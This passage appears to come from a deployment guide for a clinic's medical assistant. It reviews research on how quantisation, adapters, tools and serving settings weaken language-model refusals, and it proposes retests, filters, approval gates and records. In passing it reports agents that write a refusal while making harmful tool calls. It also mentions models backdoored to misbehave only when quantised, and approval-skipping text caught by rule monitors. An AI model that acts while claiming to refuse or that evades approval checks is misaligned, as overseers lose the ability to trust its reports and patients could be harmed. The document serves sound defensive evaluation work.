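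A quantised model can still answer ordinary questions well after it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised copies of six small models with higher-precision versions. In nine copies, answer quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. The other two were among the 12 GGUF copies at about two or three bits. None of the 22 GGUF copies at four bits or more showed this pattern, although one 4-bit copy failed the study's other safety checks. The study used only models as judges, and none of the tested models had much more than seven billion weights.

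Quantisation can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts. The original complied with 45.0% and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

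Kaya then added random errors to the original weights, matching the rounding errors in size. On average, these had almost no effect on compliance, so the specific pattern of rounding seems to determine the direction of the change. This may explain why studies disagree about the same model. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B fell 23 points, while Kaya's copy showed no significant change, though the two studies used different prompts. No 8-bit copy in Kaya's study changed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

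Quantisation may have only a modest average effect on harmful compliance. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied eight models with fewer than two billion weights. They found that 4-bit quantisation raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points when the measurements were calibrated against human labels. A keyword detector had recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals, so a retest that relies on keywords can exaggerate the damage.

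A broken copy can also look safe. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one quantised version of Gemma 7B gave no unsafe answers, but 99.8% of its answers were invalid. Evaluators should therefore count invalid answers separately.

Third parties make many of these quantised copies. *PRISM* (2026) lists the GGUF repositories used for seven models, and six belong to uploaders other than the model's developer. Such a copy is a new download and needs its own behavioural tests and file checks, including a review of its chat template. Kaya cites research in which a model was deliberately made to behave well at full precision and badly once quantised, so a copy may be unsafe even if the original passes its tests. The clinic can reduce this uncertainty by quantising its tested checkpoint itself, but it still has to test the result.

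Serving software can also reduce the precision of its cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, which leaves every file and hash unchanged. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals on 320 HarmBench prompts.

| Model | Full-precision cache | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% |
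| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 32.2% |

With the 4-bit cache, Mistral complied with 23 of the 114 requests it had refused before, but it refused 16 others it had complied with. Individual changes are therefore weak evidence of damage. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, the labels of 3% to 10% of prompts changed, but the overall rate did not change significantly. An evaluator should compare the two versions prompt by prompt and judge them by the net change.

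### Templates and system messages

Chat templates affect refusals differently in different models. According to *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), applying the template made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less likely to give harmful answers and Qwen3-4B more likely. Each model therefore has to be tested with and without its template to find out which is safer.

A system message can have a large effect too. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often models made an unsafe tool call for a request they had refused in chat. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 37% with a neutral system message, 11% with safety reminders and 25% with encouragement to use tools. For Mistral-7B, safety reminders lowered the rate only from 25% to 23%, while encouraging tool use raised it to 49%. A clinic that adds "use your tools whenever possible" to make its assistant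 more efficient may therefore weaken the assistant's refusals.

Safety reminders helped all five of those open-weight models. In *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests agents against attacks involving their tools, a safety prompt reduced attack success for seven of nine proprietary models but increased it for all four open ones. The tests differ in many ways, but an extra warning in the system message does not reliably fix a weak merge.

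### Adapters, fine-tuning and further merges

An adapter is a small file of weight changes that the software adds to a model. It lets the clinic teach the assistant a house style without storing another full checkpoint. Because it changes the weights, it can weaken refusals just as full fine-tuning can.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) trained adapters on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Harmfulness rose substantially in all three models tested, reaching 0.30 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *DataShield* (2026) examined why harmless training has this effect and found that the fine-tuned model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model had become more inclined to comply.

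The training content seems to matter more than the adapter itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, training models on their own answers to Dolly prompts caused much less damage than training them on new answers. The clinic still can't clear an adapter just by checking its training examples for harmful content.

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that adapters can be harmless separately and unsafe together, so the clinic has to test the combination it will use. For the same reason, any further merge needs the same tests as the first.

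### New tools

A model that refuses a request in chat may still act on it through a tool. Gupta and colleagues wrote matched requests, with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call for a request refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
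| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Command R looks safest, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so part of the gap may come from the wording. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusals appears as soon as a model has access to a tool, before anyone tells it to act. Adding a tool can therefore affect ordinary conversations, even if patients rarely need it.

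The effect also appears in models that handle images. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), tool use raised the rate of failed refusals by 5.7 points on average, with increases in both open and proprietary models. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that connecting models to document retrieval also lowered their refusal rates, and that safety prompts only partly restored them.

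An agent's written reply isn't enough to tell whether it refused. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Before Retrieval Begins* that seven open-weight models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful tool calls they made.

### Sampling and serving settings

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels across these runs. Changing only the seed changed the label for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0, partly because the judge was inconsistent, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

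Many of the least stable prompts were requests for copyrighted text. A higher temperature doesn't always make responses more harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found higher harmfulness at temperature 0.7 than at 0 in Llama-based models, but no clear difference in Mistral-based ones.

Serving software often processes several users' messages together in a batch, which can also change answers. Abbas and colleagues tested a common 8-bit method and found that rearranging a batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantisation did. The 4-bit method they tested did not have this problem. The test record should therefore include the batch settings and software versions.

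### The smallest useful retest

The table gives a reasonable minimum for each change. The numbers are illustrative, and riskier deployments need more.

| Change | Smallest retest |
|---|---|
| Quantised copy or lower-precision cache | 300 harmful and 150 harmless requests on the old and new versions, compared prompt by prompt |
| Chat template | A comparison of the complete text that reaches the model, then 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests |
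| System message | The same 200 requests, plus tasks that the new wording affects |
| Adapter | The 450 requests from the first row, open-ended questions and a skill test, with every adapter loaded |
| Further fine-tuning or merging | The full evaluation, because the result is a new checkpoint |
| New tool | 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary tasks with a simulated tool, scored from the call log |
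| Sampling settings | Ten answers to each of the 50 prompts that came closest to failing |
| Serving software | 20 saved prompts at temperature 0, then the requests from the first row if any answer differs |

If any of these retests finds a loss, the clinic should repeat the full evaluation. A pass rules out only a fairly large change. In Kaya's main test, 4-bit quantisation changed the label for about 18% of prompts in two of the models. At that rate, 300 paired prompts give a margin of error of about 4.8 points, which is small enough to detect Llama's ten-point shift but not a two-point one.

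The 20 saved prompts can also reveal an unannounced change. When Kaya reran 100 prompts on unchanged weights, every reply matched word for word, but only 7% to 35% of the replies from 8-bit copies matched the original's. Even at 35%, the chance that 20 independent replies would all match is less than one in a billion. The clinic could run this check every night, sending one prompt at a time to avoid batch effects. A mismatch shows only that something has changed, so the clinic would then need the first-row retest to find out whether the change matters.

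### What filters catch

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. An input filter checks the user's message before the assistant receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. *TRACE* (2026) scores filters separately on prompts, reasoning and final replies, and the clinic should likewise measure its input and output filters separately.

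*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two open models, ShieldGemma 2B and Llama Guard 3 1B, as input filters on medical questions. Both missed fewer than 2% of harmful questions. ShieldGemma wrongly blocked 1.3% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions.

Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. At these rates, ShieldGemma would block at least 98 of the harmful messages and about 129 harmless ones. Llama Guard would block about 634 harmless ones. A blocked patient should get a way to reach a nurse, because a standard refusal could leave an urgent question unanswered.

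A newer filter, LR-GUARD, missed 3.30% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05% of harmless ones, according to *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). The harmless prompts contained alarming language by design, so the filter would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary messages.

Filters can also fail by answering a harmful request instead of classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports this failure in some of the ten filters it tested on 1,445 prompts. The surrounding software should therefore block a message whenever the filter returns anything other than a recognised label.

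An input filter gives no protection when a harmless question gets a dangerous answer, such as when a parent asks about a child's medicine and the model gives the wrong dose. An output filter trained to detect weapons or hate speech may also miss the error.

### Permissions, approval and a way back

Least privilege means giving the model only the access its task needs. The code of the clinic's appointment tool should limit results to the logged-in patient's records. Then even a successful jailbreak can't make the assistant fetch another patient's appointments. The system message can include the same restriction, but the model may not follow it.

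Fixed rules can also check each call. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20, including one that flags a call if a required approval field is empty or contains text such as "skip_approval". The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools. They are predictable and take little compute, but they catch only the kinds of misuse their writers anticipated. A model-based monitor, like the one tested on the SilentCall agents, can catch some of what they miss.

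A person should approve actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting files, paying money or sending a patient's details outside the clinic. The approval screen should show the exact command or message, because the model's summary may leave out the harmful part.

The log should record each message, reply, filter decision, tool call and approval, with the configuration in use. It will contain medical information, so the clinic has to restrict access and decide when to delete the log. Staff should watch for changes in the rates of refusals, blocked messages, invalid answers and unrequested tool calls, and read a random sample of conversations that were not flagged.

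The clinic should also keep the previous model's files, template and settings together, and practise switching back to them. Restoring the old weights but keeping the new system message would create another untested configuration. A rollback can't recall messages the assistant has already sent, which is a further reason to require approval before it sends them.

### Three deployment decisions

An office worker wants to summarise reports using a merged model with no tools, on a laptop with no network connection. Weak refusals matter little here, but an omitted warning or an invented figure could matter a great deal. Using the merge would be justified if its files pass the checks and it makes at most as many serious errors as the better parent model on about 100 of the worker's own documents. If errors are occasional and easy to spot, the worker can use the summaries as drafts and check them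 against the originals. The merge is unsuitable if it repeatedly distorts one subject, or if nobody will check summaries that affect important decisions. A parent that summarises equally well is the better choice because it has fewer unknown components.

A clinic should put a public medical assistant into full use only if the exact deployed system meets every limit in the clinic's plan and a red team that has shown it can find planted faults finds no serious failure. In the earlier illustrative results, the merge complied with 14% of harmful requests in English and accepted 27% of false claims about medicines. A filter that stopped 98% of harmful requests would lower compliance to about 0.3%, if the filter and the model failed independently. The filter would not stop the model from accepting false claims, which come from patients asking ordinary questions, so the clinic should reject this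 merge.

The chat parent is the better starting point because it accepted only 12% of the false claims, but that is still too many for advice about medicines. The clinic could restrict it to questions about appointments and opening hours, pass medical questions to a nurse, and test that narrower service. A merge would be worth reconsidering only if it met the safety limits and improved medical answers by more than the test's margin of error.

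**An agent with shell access** can run commands on a computer, so one bad call can delete files or send out passwords. If 1,000 test calls produce no harmful one, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful calls is still about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls a day could make a harmful one roughly every two days. The real rate could be higher than this limit if the model has a hidden trigger that the tests didn't activate.

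Good results on ordinary tests can justify only restricted use of a merge of uncertain origin. It should run on a disposable machine with no passwords, copies of only the files it needs, and access to a short list of network addresses, and irreversible actions should require approval. The merge should be rejected if it makes an unexplained upload, tries to get around a restriction, or has a recipe that doesn't reproduce the published weights. If the job requires real credentials, a tested parent model from a developer who can account for its training is the better choice, with the other restrictions still in place. Small gains on a coding benchmark don't justify adding several unknown parents to a system that can run commands.

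### What to keep on record

The record should let someone who wasn't involved in the deployment rebuild the system and understand why the clinic approved it.

| Keep | Question it answers after a failure |
|---|---|
| Hashes of all files, including templates and adapters | Was the live model the one that passed? |
| Merge recipe, random seed and exact parent versions | Which parent could the fault have come from? |
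| System message, tools, permissions, sampling and software settings | Did something outside the weights change? |
| Versions of the test prompts, judge and scoring rules | Did the tests cover this kind of request? |
| Full results for the merge, its parents and the base model | Was the fault already visible? |
| Accepted risks, with the reason, the person responsible and a review date | Did the clinic know about the risk, and who agreed to it? |

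Suppose a parent reports that the assistant recommended an adult dose for a toddler. Staff identify the configuration from the log and confirm that the hashes match the approved files. They replay the saved conversation 20 times on the live 4-bit copy and get the wrong dose 12 times. The full-precision merge gives the right dose every time, so quantisation is the likely cause. According to the test record, the 4-bit copy was retested without any questions about children's doses. The clinic returns to the previous model, contacts other families who asked similar questions, and adds questions about children's doses to the tests for every later copy.
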